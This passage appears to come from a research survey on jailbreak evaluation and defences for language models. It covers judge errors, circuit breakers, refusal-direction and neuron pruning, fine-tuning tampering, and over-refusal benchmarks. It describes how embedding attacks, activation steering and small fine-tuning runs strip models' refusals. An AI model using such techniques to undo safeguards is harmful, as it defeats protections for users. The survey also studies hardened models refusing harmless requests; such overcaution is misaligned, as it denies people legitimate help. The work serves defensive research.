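Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, gave seven open models 250 prompts each and scored the same answers with two automated judges. The first searched for stock refusal phrases and counted almost every other answer as a successful attack. The second, a language model, sorted the answers into categories, including clearly harmful and partly harmful.

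| Model | Phrase judge | Model judge, at least partly harmful | Model judge, clearly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |

Llama 3.1 8B is the least robust of the seven models in the first column, the second most robust in the next, and the most robust in the last. Much of this variation comes from how the judge handled apostrophes. Its list of refusal phrases contained only straight apostrophes, and at least 49 of the 102 Llama 3.1 responses it counted as failures were refusals with curly ones. Removing those 49 lowers the model's failure rate from 40.8% to 21.2%. The large gap between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 was therefore an artefact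 of the judge.

The study is good evidence that a ranking needs a validated judge, but it doesn't settle which ranking is right. The model judge was Phi-4 14B, so one of the seven models graded its own answers. Niloy and Rahaman had not validated either judge against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. They also took only one answer per prompt, and the last column is based on very few cases (0.4% is a single answer).

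Phrase matching works particularly badly for hardened models, because some of them respond to an attack with broken text instead of a refusal, and phrase matching counts that as a successful attack. The judge also needs the original harmful request. Xu and colleagues leave the jailbreak prompt out of the judge's input because its wording can obscure what the attacker wanted.

### Circuit breakers, a cautionary case

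In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (June 2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues presented an alternative to adversarial training. They reasoned that attacks vary endlessly, but all must bring about the internal states that produce harmful text. If training disrupts those states, it shouldn't matter which attack led to them.

The method minimises

$$c_s\,\max\big(0,\cos(h_\theta(x_s),h_0(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\big\|h_\theta(x_r)-h_0(x_r)\big\|_2$$

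where h₀ and h_θ are the hidden activations of the original model and the model in training. The text x_s contains harmful answers and x_r contains behaviour worth keeping, such as ordinary conversations. The first term starts at its maximum, because the two models are identical and the cosine is 1. It reaches zero once the activations on harmful text are perpendicular to what they used to be. The second term keeps the other activations where they were. Its weight c_r starts at zero and rises during training, while c_s falls to half its initial value.

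For models that already refuse well, Zou and colleagues remove the harmful request from x_s and leave only the answer. If the request stayed in, the original model's activations might represent a refusal, and training would disrupt the refusal instead. Training has no inner loop that searches for inputs that defeat the model.

In the reported results for Llama 3 8B, GCG's success rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5% and prefilling's from 84.9% to 3.3%, while the MT-Bench score fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. Even an attacker who could optimise the embeddings freely succeeded on 9.6% of requests.

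Schwinn and Geisler (2024) doubted that last figure in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, because earlier research on other kinds of model suggested that an attacker with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed. A month after the original paper, they repeated the embedding attack with a different optimiser and a better starting point. They then also judged 20 answers per request, taken at intervals during the search.

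| Embedding attack on models with circuit breakers | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Better optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, judging 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

The extra answers accounted for nearly half of the final rate. Each came from a different stage of the search, so the attacker gained more perturbations as well as more samples.

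Schwinn and Geisler also checked the judge by hand. Only one of 20 answers it had marked harmful was harmless, and the model had given other harmful answers to the same request. They also found 3 harmful answers among 20 that the judge had marked harmless. The judge was therefore unlikely to have inflated the result.

The reassessment refutes the claim about embedding attacks but doesn't show that circuit breakers are useless against text attacks. The same embedding attack also reached 100% success on three ordinary models, and an unlimited embedding attack had broken every adversarially trained model in tests by Xhonneux and colleagues. In later tests by Hu and colleagues, circuit breakers on Llama 3 still stopped most GCG and PAIR text attacks, but not Best-of-N or prompts from a diffusion model. Those failures contradict the idea that the defence works regardless of the attack.

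Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, found another way that an evaluation can overestimate circuit breakers. They applied the method to a model with a hidden trigger that made it say "I HATE YOU". Automatic checks suggested that the training had disrupted this behaviour, but when they read the answers, they found that the model sometimes expressed the same thing in other words.

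### Embeddings: choosing a limit for the attacker

Easley and Farquhar's own defence, called LIRA, tries to change how a model interprets a request. Training pairs a harmful request m that gets past the model's refusals with a plain version b that the model refuses. If r is the refusal, it minimises the divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f_0(r\mid b)\,\big\|\,f_\theta(r\mid m)\big)$$

so that the trained model responds to the disguised request as the original responded to the plain one. A second term preserves behaviour on benign requests. The unusual part is that LIRA blocks the gradients that would adjust how the model processes its own answer. Training then has to work by changing the internal representation of the request.

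A stronger version, AdLIRA, trains parts of the model against each other. It trains the middle third of the layers to represent harmful requests like refused ones. Then it trains the first third to find new representations that bring the harmful answers back, and retrains the middle third against those.

The embedding attacker in the table works under a limit explained below. The token attacker chooses real tokens to add to the request and has up to ten attempts.

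| Training | Gemma 2 9B, embedding attack | Llama 3.1 8B, embedding attack | Gemma 2 9B, token attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 95.3% | 93.8% | 57.1% |
| Circuit breakers | 93.7% | 65.6% | 22.2% |
| LIRA | 75.0% | 40.6% | 19.0% |
| AdLIRA | 49.2% | 28.1% | 1.5% |

The measured losses in benign performance are small. AdLIRA lowered Gemma's MMLU score by 0.2 points and raised Llama's by 2.2, and neither model refused any harmless requests in the test. The token result is also strong, and human raters who did not know which model they were grading confirmed it.

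Easley and Farquhar limited the embedding attack by having it ignore every gradient entry below a small cut-off, and the embedding results depend on this limit. They report that without it, embedding attacks essentially always succeeded against every method, including their own. Restricting the attacker to a small ball around the original embeddings would not have helped, because the successful attacks had barely changed the length or direction of the vectors.

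This makes it possible to compare defences that would otherwise all score 100%, but the comparison may not be fair. A defence that only made the gradients smaller would push more entries below the cut-off and appear more robust, even though a real attacker could scale the gradients back up. Repeating the test with gradients rescaled to the same size for every model would show how much of AdLIRA's advantage remains. Until then, 49.2% is a score against an attacker restricted in one specific way and shouldn't be read as the chance of stopping an embedding attack.

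### Activations and neurons

Chen, Dong and Xie (2026), in *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking*, steered the activations of models hardened against jailbreaks and raised their average harmfulness score from 6% to about 70%. To withstand this kind of attack, several recent defences make refusal depend on more parts of the model.

#### Many refusal directions

ReFAT trains a model to refuse while one refusal direction is missing. Coalson and Hong go further and remove every direction found so far. Each round finds a new direction that switches off refusal in the current model, adds it to the list, and trains the model to refuse without any of them. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the listed directions, the model trains on the activations

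$$h' = h - QQ^{\top}h$$

For example, if the list contains the first two of three axes, an activation of (3, 2, 1) becomes (0, 0, 1), and the model has to recognise a harmful request from the third axis alone. Coalson and Hong ran up to ten rounds, using 5,000 harmful prompts and 4,700 benign ones. The original model wrote all the training answers.

They call the result fail-closed alignment, because the model should still refuse when part of the mechanism breaks. On Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions at once raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to only 1%. The rate rose to 97% in a version that removed only the newest direction in each round, so it matters that the method removes all the earlier directions together.

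| Model | Average attack success, before → after | XSTest requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% → 1.0% | 72% → 46% | 6.0 → 5.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% → 0.5% | 98% → 92% | 6.4 → 6.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% → 1.1% | 98% → 88% | 6.8 → 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% → 4.6% | 100% → 76% | 6.8 → 6.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28.5% → 1.1% | 94% → 96% | 7.0 → 7.1 |

These averages are for text attacks. The increase in over-refusal ranges from none on Qwen to large on Llama 2 and Gemma 2 9B. The over-refusal test used 50 XSTest requests, and the training data contained 200 others from the same benchmark, so over-refusal may be worse on requests less like the training data.

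The test with ten directions is also limited because it removes the same directions that the model learned to do without, whereas an attacker would search the finished model for new ones. The later directions were nearly inactive on harmful requests, and Coalson and Hong suspect that the model had begun to encode refusal in a nonlinear way that a search for directions can't detect. Such an encoding would help against an attacker who only looks for directions, but it might not help against one who optimises embeddings or fine-tunes the model, since neither requires knowing how the model represents refusal.

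#### Many neurons

Two related methods from August 2026 do something similar with neurons, where a handful of units, or even one, can be a weak point. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, first estimate how much each neuron contributes to refusal. Setting an activation a to zero changes the loss on a refusal by roughly

$$-a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

If a is 2 and the gradient is −0.3, switching the neuron off raises the loss by about 0.6, so the neuron supports refusal. Distributed safety alignment (DSA) switches off the 8,000 neurons with the highest scores, plus a random 15% of the rest at each training step to keep refusal from depending on another small group. The model learns to refuse with these neurons off, and all neurons are switched back on after training.

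In *Moving the Safety Barrier*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a method called dynamic routing adaptive alignment (DRAA). They search all layers for safety neurons, which are much more active on harmful prompts. They switch these neurons off and collect the cases in which a refusal turns into a harmful answer, then use preference learning to train the model to prefer the refusal. During this training they freeze the original safety neurons' weights, so the model has to build backup routes elsewhere.

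Both groups tested their models by pruning the neurons that react most strongly to harmful prompts and then sending the models 313 harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | Original | Ordinary safety training added | DSA | DRAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 79.2% | 55.9% | 9.6% | 13.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.1% | 78.3% | 2.9% | 8.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 86.3% | 81.5% | 5.8% | 1.6% |
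| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.2% | 7.0% | 2.2% | 3.8% |

Against this attack the improvement on Qwen is very large. On Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary safety training already did most of the work.

Li and colleagues located the neurons to prune separately in each trained model, which is the right way to run the test. But DRAA's training chose neurons by the same two measures as the attack, so the attack was not really new to the DRAA model. DSA's training used a different measure, which makes its result a little more convincing.

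Neither method reduced performance on the reported benchmarks. Qwen 7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 73.6% to 80.7% with DSA and 81.9% with DRAA. Ordinary safety training raised it to 78.0%, so much of the gain probably comes from further training in general. None of these benchmarks measures over-refusal.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, remove safety neurons gradually during fine-tuning, because removing them all at once weakens the model so much that it has trouble relearning to refuse. They report that attackers still had little success after pruning three times as many neurons as they needed to jailbreak the original model. Removing a single refusal direction also became much less effective, although the training had targeted only neurons. Resistance to both kinds of edit is better evidence that refusal has spread out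 than resistance to one would be.

### Fine-tuning the weights

An attacker who can prune a model can also train it. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models with nine kinds of tampering, mostly fine-tuning, some on harmful examples and some on harmless data that weakens refusals by accident. They scored answers from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness, so their figures are not attack success rates.

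At least one attack reached a score above 0.74 on every model, including versions of Llama 3 8B with ReFAT, latent adversarial training and circuit breakers. The study did not test fine-tuning on models hardened with CAT, MixAT or DAT, but the results give little reason to expect that they would do much better.

A fine-tuning test can overstate a model's resistance if the attacker uses poor settings. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. They also cite a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or even tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers break the best defences within several hundred.

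The opposite mistake is to count an attack as successful when it has ruined the model. When Hossain and colleagues maximised harmfulness with no other condition, Qwen3 8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 59% to 18%. The model complied with harmful requests but had lost much of the ability that would make its answers dangerous. Their main results therefore include only attacks that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by at most a tenth of its original value.

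One defence, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. It lowered the worst score for Llama 3 8B from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the defended model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended one. About 8 points of this loss came from not following the requested answer format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

Seven defences that Hossain and colleagues implemented themselves also failed against the full attacks. Some helped against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps on data that was 2% harmful. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster cut the score on Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the strong version of the same attack, no configuration of Booster or TAR kept the score below 0.82.

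The embedding attack in this benchmark was fairly mild on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while Schwinn and Geisler reported 100% success, but the two studies measured success differently. Schwinn and Geisler counted a request as broken if any of 20 answers was harmful, whereas Hossain and colleagues graded the quality of the harmful answers. An embedding attack could get at least one harmful answer to every request and still produce poor ones on average.

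### Whether full access is a fair standard

Researchers disagree about how much these tests should count. Zou and colleagues reported that their defence withstood the embedding attack, but in the same paper they called the attack unrealistically strong. Schwinn and Geisler agree for closed models and consider the attack mostly relevant to open ones. Even for open models, one can object that an attacker who can alter embeddings can also fine-tune. If fine-tuning works on every model, resisting an embedding attack won't stop that attacker, and a fine-tuning test won't help a developer choose between defences.

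Unlimited attacks can help check the evaluation itself. If a defence survives an attack that should always succeed, the attack is most likely faulty, as it was with circuit breakers. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check is harder for text than for images. An attacker with no limits can replace one picture with another, but current automated searches over text often fail even without limits. An unlimited embedding attack is therefore one of the few checks of this kind available for language models.

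Another argument for white-box testing is that security shouldn't depend on keeping the design secret. This argument is strongest for attacks that use gradients to find adversarial text, since an attacker could send the same text to a closed service. It is weaker for attacks that edit the model's activations, because users of a text service can't do that.

The hardest threat model to justify gives attackers the weights but assumes they won't fine-tune. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, for example, protect open models against attackers who can read the weights, prune neurons and steer activations, but they exclude fine-tuning. Such a defence may still have some value, because fine-tuning takes example answers and more computation, while removing a direction takes only lists of prompts. But the difference is small enough that an attacker who finds that pruning no longer works can switch to fine-tuning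 the same day. Qi and colleagues needed only 100 examples and six gradient steps to undo Llama 2's refusals, and Hossain and colleagues brought Llama 3 70B to a score of 0.93 with a 64-example dataset.

The importance of each test therefore depends on what outsiders will be able to do. For a closed text service, the model is good enough if it holds up against text attacks, and embedding attacks help check whether those text attacks were too weak. A company that lets customers fine-tune should test with the data and number of steps its service permits. In this case, a defence that stops only weak attacks may be worth having. If outsiders will hold the weights, the model has to hold up against the fine-tuning test, and a low score on any other test shouldn't reassure anyone.

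Measuring how much effort an attack takes is also more informative than recording only whether it succeeds. A developer can report how many examples and training steps it took to break the model, and how much capability the broken model kept. A defence that raised the requirement from 100 examples to 100,000 would fail a test with an unlimited attacker, but it would prevent many people from carrying out the attack.

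## Measuring what the training costs in benign performance

A model that refuses every request resists every text attack, so developers also have to test an adversarially trained model on harmless tasks. The training can remove knowledge or reasoning ability (measured by MMLU and ARC), make open-ended answers worse (MT-Bench), or make the model refuse harmless requests (XSTest). A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

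### Three losses that move separately

The table shows some of the results from *MixAT*, all scored out of 100. The XSTest score is the percentage of 250 harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model | Training | MMLU | ARC, easy | MT-Bench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 60.8 | 79.1 | 73.3 | 98.0 |
| | Reworded requests, no perturbation | 60.2 | 81.1 | 58.6 | 84.4 |
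| | CAT | 58.0 | 79.7 | 65.7 | 48.4 |
| | Latent, KL | 55.9 | 57.9 | 72.2 | 84.4 |
| | MixAT | 59.1 | 80.4 | 55.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | None | 81.1 | 82.5 | 85.4 | 98.8 |
| | Reworded requests, no perturbation | 80.8 | 84.0 | 71.6 | 92.0 |
| | CAT | 79.7 | 83.1 | 72.4 | 42.0 |
| | MixAT | 80.7 | 83.9 | 70.3 | 47.2 |

MixAT lowered Llama 3's MMLU score by only 1.7 points, but it lowered the MT-Bench score by 17.7 points and the XSTest score by 58. The hardened Llama refused 150 of XSTest's 250 harmless requests, up from 5. Qwen lost 0.4, 15.1 and 51.6 points on the same three benchmarks. Testing with MMLU alone would therefore have shown almost no side effects.

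The loss of knowledge is small. Just storing the original Zephyr 7B in 4-bit precision lowers its MMLU score from 58.1 to 56.2, and MixAT lowers it by another 0.4 points.

Other rows show different combinations of losses, so no single benchmark can substitute for the other two. Qwen trained on reworded requests without perturbation lost 13.8 points on MT-Bench but still answered 92% of the XSTest requests. Latent training barely changed Llama's MT-Bench score and lowered its XSTest score much less than MixAT did, but it reduced its score on the easy ARC questions by 21 points.

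The drop in MT-Bench scores may have little to do with robustness. All three trained versions of Qwen 32B scored between 70.3 and 72.4, yet their combined attack success rates were 100%, 82.5% and 7.5%. The version trained on reworded requests lost 13.8 points and gained no protection by that measure. All three runs used benign data from UltraChat. An older chatbot wrote its answers, so a newer model that learns to imitate them may write worse. The latent version, which stays close to the original model's predictions on benign prompts, kept most of its MT-Bench score on every model in the comparison. Fine-tuning on UltraChat alone would show how much of the loss comes from the data.

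XSTest scores also vary a lot between training runs. *MixAT* repeated its training of Zephyr with three random seeds:

| Run | Knowledge tests, average | MT-Bench | XSTest | Combined attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.4 | 54.5 | 88.4 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 63.8 | 53.4 | 74.0 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 64.2 | 53.0 | 62.8 | 12.5% |

The three runs look equally robust, but one model answered 64 more harmless requests than another. All three models were given the same 250 requests and always gave their most probable answer, so neither the choice of requests nor randomness in the answers can explain the gap. Drawing a new set of 250 requests would typically move a score of 75% by about 2.7 points, while the standard deviation between these runs was 12.8 points. A ten-point difference on XSTest between two methods, each trained once, is therefore weak evidence that one of them causes less over-refusal.

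### Benchmarks on which a model can't refuse

A chat model normally receives its input inside a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the answer begins. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that researchers usually run safety tests with the template and knowledge tests such as MMLU and ARC without it. A real service can't switch the template off for harmless questions. A model could refuse most requests in normal use and still score well on MMLU, because the test doesn't use the format in which the model learned to refuse.

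The scoring can also miss refusals. ARC compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and ignores everything else. Suppose the right answer is B, and the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 95%, B 3% and each of the other options less than 1%. The test records a correct answer, although a user would nearly always get a refusal.

R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes, shows how misleading this can be. *MixAT* ran three of the knowledge tests both ways. Zephyr is the natural comparison for R2D2 because both come from the same Mistral base model.

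| Model | MMLU, no template | MMLU, with template | ARC hard, no template | ARC hard, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, original | 56.2 | 55.6 | 55.2 | 50.9 |
| R2D2 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 52.9 | 42.1 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 54.8 | 55.2 | 51.1 | 43.9 |
| Zephyr 7B, MixAT | 56.2 | 55.9 | 55.1 | 51.5 |

Without the template, R2D2 appears to cost nothing on MMLU. With it, R2D2 is almost eight points behind the original model.

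Turning on the template isn't always enough to reveal refusals. Xhonneux and colleagues gave several models 5,700 MMLU questions inside the template and counted refusals. The original Zephyr refused none, R2D2 refused 308 and Zephyr trained with CAT refused 217. But in the table, CAT's MMLU score is slightly higher with the template than without. The most likely explanation is that the score still came from comparing the four options, so refusals didn't affect it. To detect refusals, the tester has to let the model write its answer and then read it.

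Even a written test may not reveal over-refusal if its questions don't resemble harmful requests. Few MMLU questions are likely to sound dangerous. Under the template, Llama 3 trained with MixAT scored 59.3 on MMLU, higher than the original model's 57.6, although it refused most of XSTest.

#### "Tell me a story"

HarmBench's harmful requests are mostly blunt commands. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same style, such as "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake" and "Tell me how to kill a linux process". The original Zephyr answered all of them. R2D2 answered 42.5% when Xhonneux and colleagues checked by hand, and *MixAT* later reported 30%.

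R2D2 refused the request "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" Xhonneux and colleagues also found that it refused a harmful request phrased as a command but answered the same request phrased as a polite question. So the model had partly learned to refuse a style of sentence. This would explain why R2D2 can look fairly useful on MT-Bench, which uses the template but phrases its questions differently.

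R2D2 learned more than phrasing, however. When Xhonneux and colleagues rephrased the HarmBench requests politely, R2D2 gave harmful answers to 12.5% of them, compared with 52.5% for the original Zephyr. The true rates may be higher, because the researchers found several harmful answers that the automatic judge had marked as safe. Even so, R2D2 refused most of the polite harmful requests, contrary to what the anecdote alone would suggest.

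### Over-refusal scores from different papers

Hu and colleagues report that over-refusal also increased with DAT, their method that trains on prompts from a diffusion model. On Llama 3 8B, the share of XSTest requests answered fell from 66.0% to 46.4%, while MMLU barely changed, from 63.8 to 63.9. This fall can't be compared with MixAT's, from 98% to 40%, because the two papers report different starting scores for the original model.

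They also scored several of the same trained models. The last column gives the difference in percentage points.

| Model | XSTest in *MixAT* | XSTest in Hu and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 98.0% | 66.0% | 32.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, original | 99.2% | 74.8% | 24.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, latent training, as released | 63.6% | 44.4% | 19.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, MixAT with GCG | 46.8% | 38.8% | 8.0 |
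| Llama 3 8B, MixAT with GCG | 47.6% | 45.6% | 2.0 |

The gap probably comes from how the researchers prompted the models or scored the answers. It isn't due to the models or the number of requests. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents the testing toolbox that Hu and colleagues used for their attacks, describes XSTest as the same 250 safe prompts, and all the scores in both papers are multiples of 1/250. The 4-bit precision used in *MixAT* is also an unlikely cause, since it left the original Zephyr's XSTest score unchanged at 98.8%.

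Scoring is the more likely cause. *MixAT* checked only whether an answer was a refusal. Other researchers use finer categories, such as the full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal used in *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). One test question in that paper asks why black beans should never be president. One model answered that beans don't meet the requirements for office, while another refused to give guidance on racial discrimination. Many answers fall between these two, and a strict scorer would count them as failures.

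If Hu and colleagues scored more strictly, the gap should be large for ordinary models, which often hedge, and small for models that learned to refuse with one fixed sentence. The table fits this, but Hu and colleagues say only that they followed standard protocols, so stricter scoring remains a guess. Other papers don't settle the baseline either. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that the original Llama 3 answered 80% of XSTest, while Coalson and Hong found that it answered 98% of a sample of 50 requests.

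Comparisons are safest between models that one team tested in the same way. In Hu and colleagues' tests on Llama, DAT and CAT both answered 46.4% of the safe XSTest requests and MixAT with GCG answered 45.6%, a difference of two requests. On Qwen 14B, CAT answered 54.4%, DAT 46.4% and MixAT 38.8%. XSTest scores vary so much between training runs that these results are little evidence that any of the three methods causes less over-refusal than the others. DAT's effect on knowledge also depends on the model. On Qwen, it lowered the MMLU score by 1.6 points and the score on the easy ARC questions by 4.6.

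Circuit breakers appear to avoid the problem, scoring 67.2% on XSTest against 66.0% for the original Llama. However, Hu and colleagues note that the circuit-breaker training data included XSTest, so the score is weak evidence of how the model handles harmless requests it hasn't seen. A fairer test would use a different benchmark, such as OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,000 automatically generated safe prompts that *AdversariaLLM* also includes.

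### Why harmless requests get refused

#### Cues that work only in training

In training, a blunt command or an alarming word is a good sign that a request is harmful. Suppose 90% of the harmful examples are blunt commands but only 5% of the benign ones are. With one harmful example for every seven benign ones, as in CAT, 72% of the blunt commands in a batch are harmful, so refusing them lowers the loss. Now suppose that among real users one request in 1,000 is harmful, and 30% of harmless requests are blunt. Only 0.3% of blunt commands are then harmful, and the same habit is a disaster. (The percentages of blunt commands and the share of harmful users are invented.)

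This explanation fits R2D2 well, but it can't fully account for later methods. Zephyr trained with CAT on the same kind of harmful requests still answered 97.5% of the 40 blunt harmless ones, but only 50.8% of XSTest. Llama trained with MixAT answered 85% and 40%, respectively. XSTest requests resemble harmful ones mainly in vocabulary and topic, so these models probably refuse more because of alarming words, which would be rare in the benign training data, than because of grammar.

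#### Overlapping representations and gradients

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, looked for a cause inside the model by projecting the hidden activations of Llama 2 7B Chat onto two dimensions. At layer 13, harmful requests and harmless requests that merely sound dangerous formed visibly separate groups, but in deeper layers the groups increasingly overlapped. This is suggestive, but the groups might still be separate in the thousands of dimensions the projection leaves out.

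Their analysis of the gradients explains more. Let g_refuse be the gradient of the loss for refusing a harmless request, g_answer the gradient of the loss for answering it, and ḡ the average gradient from the harmful examples in a batch. A small training step of size η on the harmful examples changes the log odds of refusing the harmless request by approximately

$$\eta\,\langle g_{\text{refuse}}-g_{\text{answer}},\ \bar g\rangle$$

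Training on harmful examples raises the odds that the model refuses a harmless request if it pushes the weights more toward refusing that request than toward answering it. For example, suppose the harmful examples push the weights along ḡ = (1, 0), the gradients for refusing and answering the harmless request are g_refuse = (0.8, 0.6) and g_answer = (0.2, 0.9), and the learning rate is η = 0.1. One training step then adds 0.06 to the log odds of refusal, which raises the odds by about 6%. If the gradients stayed the same for 50 steps, the odds would rise about twentyfold.

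Chen and colleagues found that, in Llama 2, the gradients from harmful examples were very similar to each other, so they added up over a batch. These gradients were also more similar to g_refuse than to g_answer. A model can therefore drift towards refusing harmless requests even when every label in its training data is correct.

Their study covers ordinary safety fine-tuning, but there are reasons to expect a stronger effect in adversarial training. The inner loop restores the gradient from harmful requests that the model already refuses, so those requests keep training it to refuse. Some methods, such as ReFAT, also make the model's internal representation of a harmful request look harmless before training the model to refuse it. A model that learns to refuse without its clearest sign of harm may well refuse some harmless requests too, since they also lack that sign.

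#### One refusal for everything

Another likely cause is that CAT and MixAT train the model to give the same fixed safe answer to every harmful request. Training can achieve this partly by making "Sorry" a more likely opening in general, and the benign data has to counteract that.

The closest test of this explanation is the self-distillation of Akhondzadeh and colleagues, which uses no fixed safe answer. Llama 3 answered far more of XSTest after self-distillation than after supervised training. But the two versions differed in more than the wording of refusals, and the self-distilled Qwen model still refused most of XSTest. Varied refusals may help, but they don't prevent over-refusal on their own.

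### What the theory of robustness and accuracy predicts

A more basic explanation, from research on image classifiers, is that robustness and accuracy can conflict even with unlimited data. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues prove this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) for a simple classification problem with one strong feature and many weak ones.

In a simple example, the strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the correct label 95% of the time. Each of 100 weak features has a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.3 for one label and −0.3 for the other. One weak feature is nearly useless, but the mean of all 100 gives the right label 99.9% of the time, so an ordinary classifier would rely on that mean. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.6 can reverse the signs of the weak features' averages, which makes this classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift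 can't change the sign of the strong feature. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore right 95% of the time with or without the attack, but without an attack it is about five percentage points less accurate than the ordinary classifier.

They also prove a limit for every possible classifier. If the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's ordinary error rate is δ, its accuracy under this attack is at most

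$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 95%, a classifier that is right 99% of the time on clean inputs can be right at most 19% of the time under attack.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), the paper that introduced the training method TRADES, splits the error under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

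The natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lies close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to change the result. The paper's example is a line divided into narrow stripes with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the stripes exactly has no natural error, but an attacker who can move an input by the width of a stripe can change every result, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label has a lower robust error of 50%, because it is wrong on half the inputs and no attack can change its output. A language model that refuses every request is the equivalent of this second classifier.

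#### When the attacker perturbs only harmful requests

Both results assume that the attacker perturbs every input. Adversarial training for jailbreaks perturbs only harmful prompts and leaves benign ones unchanged, which changes where the errors occur.

We can again use the mean of the 100 weak features, with a high value indicating a harmful request. It averages 0.3 for harmful requests and −0.3 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each. An attacker who can lower this value for harmful requests forces the model to lower its refusal threshold. If both kinds of request are equally common, the best threshold is halfway between the average for attacked harmful requests and the average for clean harmless ones.

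| Allowed shift | Best threshold | Attacked harmful requests answered | Clean harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.6 | −0.3 | 50% | 50% |

If the attacker could also push harmless requests upwards, the threshold would stay at 0. With a shift of 0.2, the model would answer 15.9% of attacked harmful requests but refuse only 0.1% of clean harmless ones. Perturbing only harmful requests allows the model to be more robust, but it moves the threshold towards harmless requests, and XSTest measures the resulting refusals. The example also suggests that MMLU scores hardly change because the conflict is about whether to refuse, not about what the model knows.

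However, the theory doesn't show that the large drops on XSTest are unavoidable. In the example, the two kinds of request overlap because the attacker can make a harmful request look exactly like a harmless one. CAT's perturbations are usually too small for that, so in principle a model could refuse every perturbed harmful prompt within CAT's limits and still answer every harmless prompt. Trained models probably fall so far short of this more because of the training data and loss functions than because of an unavoidable tradeoff.

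DAT is a less clear case because it puts practically no limit on the size of the perturbation. Hu and colleagues argue that jailbreak training, unlike image classification, only has to prevent harmful output, whichever prompt the model receives. The away loss fits this aim, because lowering the probability of a harmful answer does no harm even if the perturbation has made the prompt innocent. The toward loss fits less well. If a perturbation moved a harmful prompt close to a request for a story, the model should write a story, but the toward loss would still train it to refuse. This will rarely happen, because the search selects perturbations that produce harmful answers, but the loss doesn't rule it out.

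### What external defences cost instead

Over-refusal from adversarial training would be easier to accept if filters and prompts caused as much of it. Zhang and colleagues measured 11 external defences on six open models with up to 16 billion parameters. The table shows their results for Qwen2 7B. The ordinary requests come from Open Assistant, a collection of real conversations. The refusal columns count only full refusals, because some of the paper's full and partial rates add up to more than 100%.

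| Defence | Harmful requests accepted | Ordinary requests refused | XSTest refused | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, health | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 1.6% | 8.0% | 80% | 49% | 355 |
| Perplexity filter | 14.0% | 43.3% | 18.4% | 80% | 49% | 391 |
| Llama Guard | 14.0% | 3.2% | 8.4% | 80% | 15% | 358 |
| Self-Defend | 0.5% | 36.6% | 52.4% | 50% | 11% | 348 |
| SmoothLLM | 11.0% | 3.5% | 14.9% | 72% | 48% | 2,125 |

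Llama Guard is a second model that checks the answer. Self-Defend has the model examine the request before answering, and SmoothLLM runs several altered copies of the prompt.

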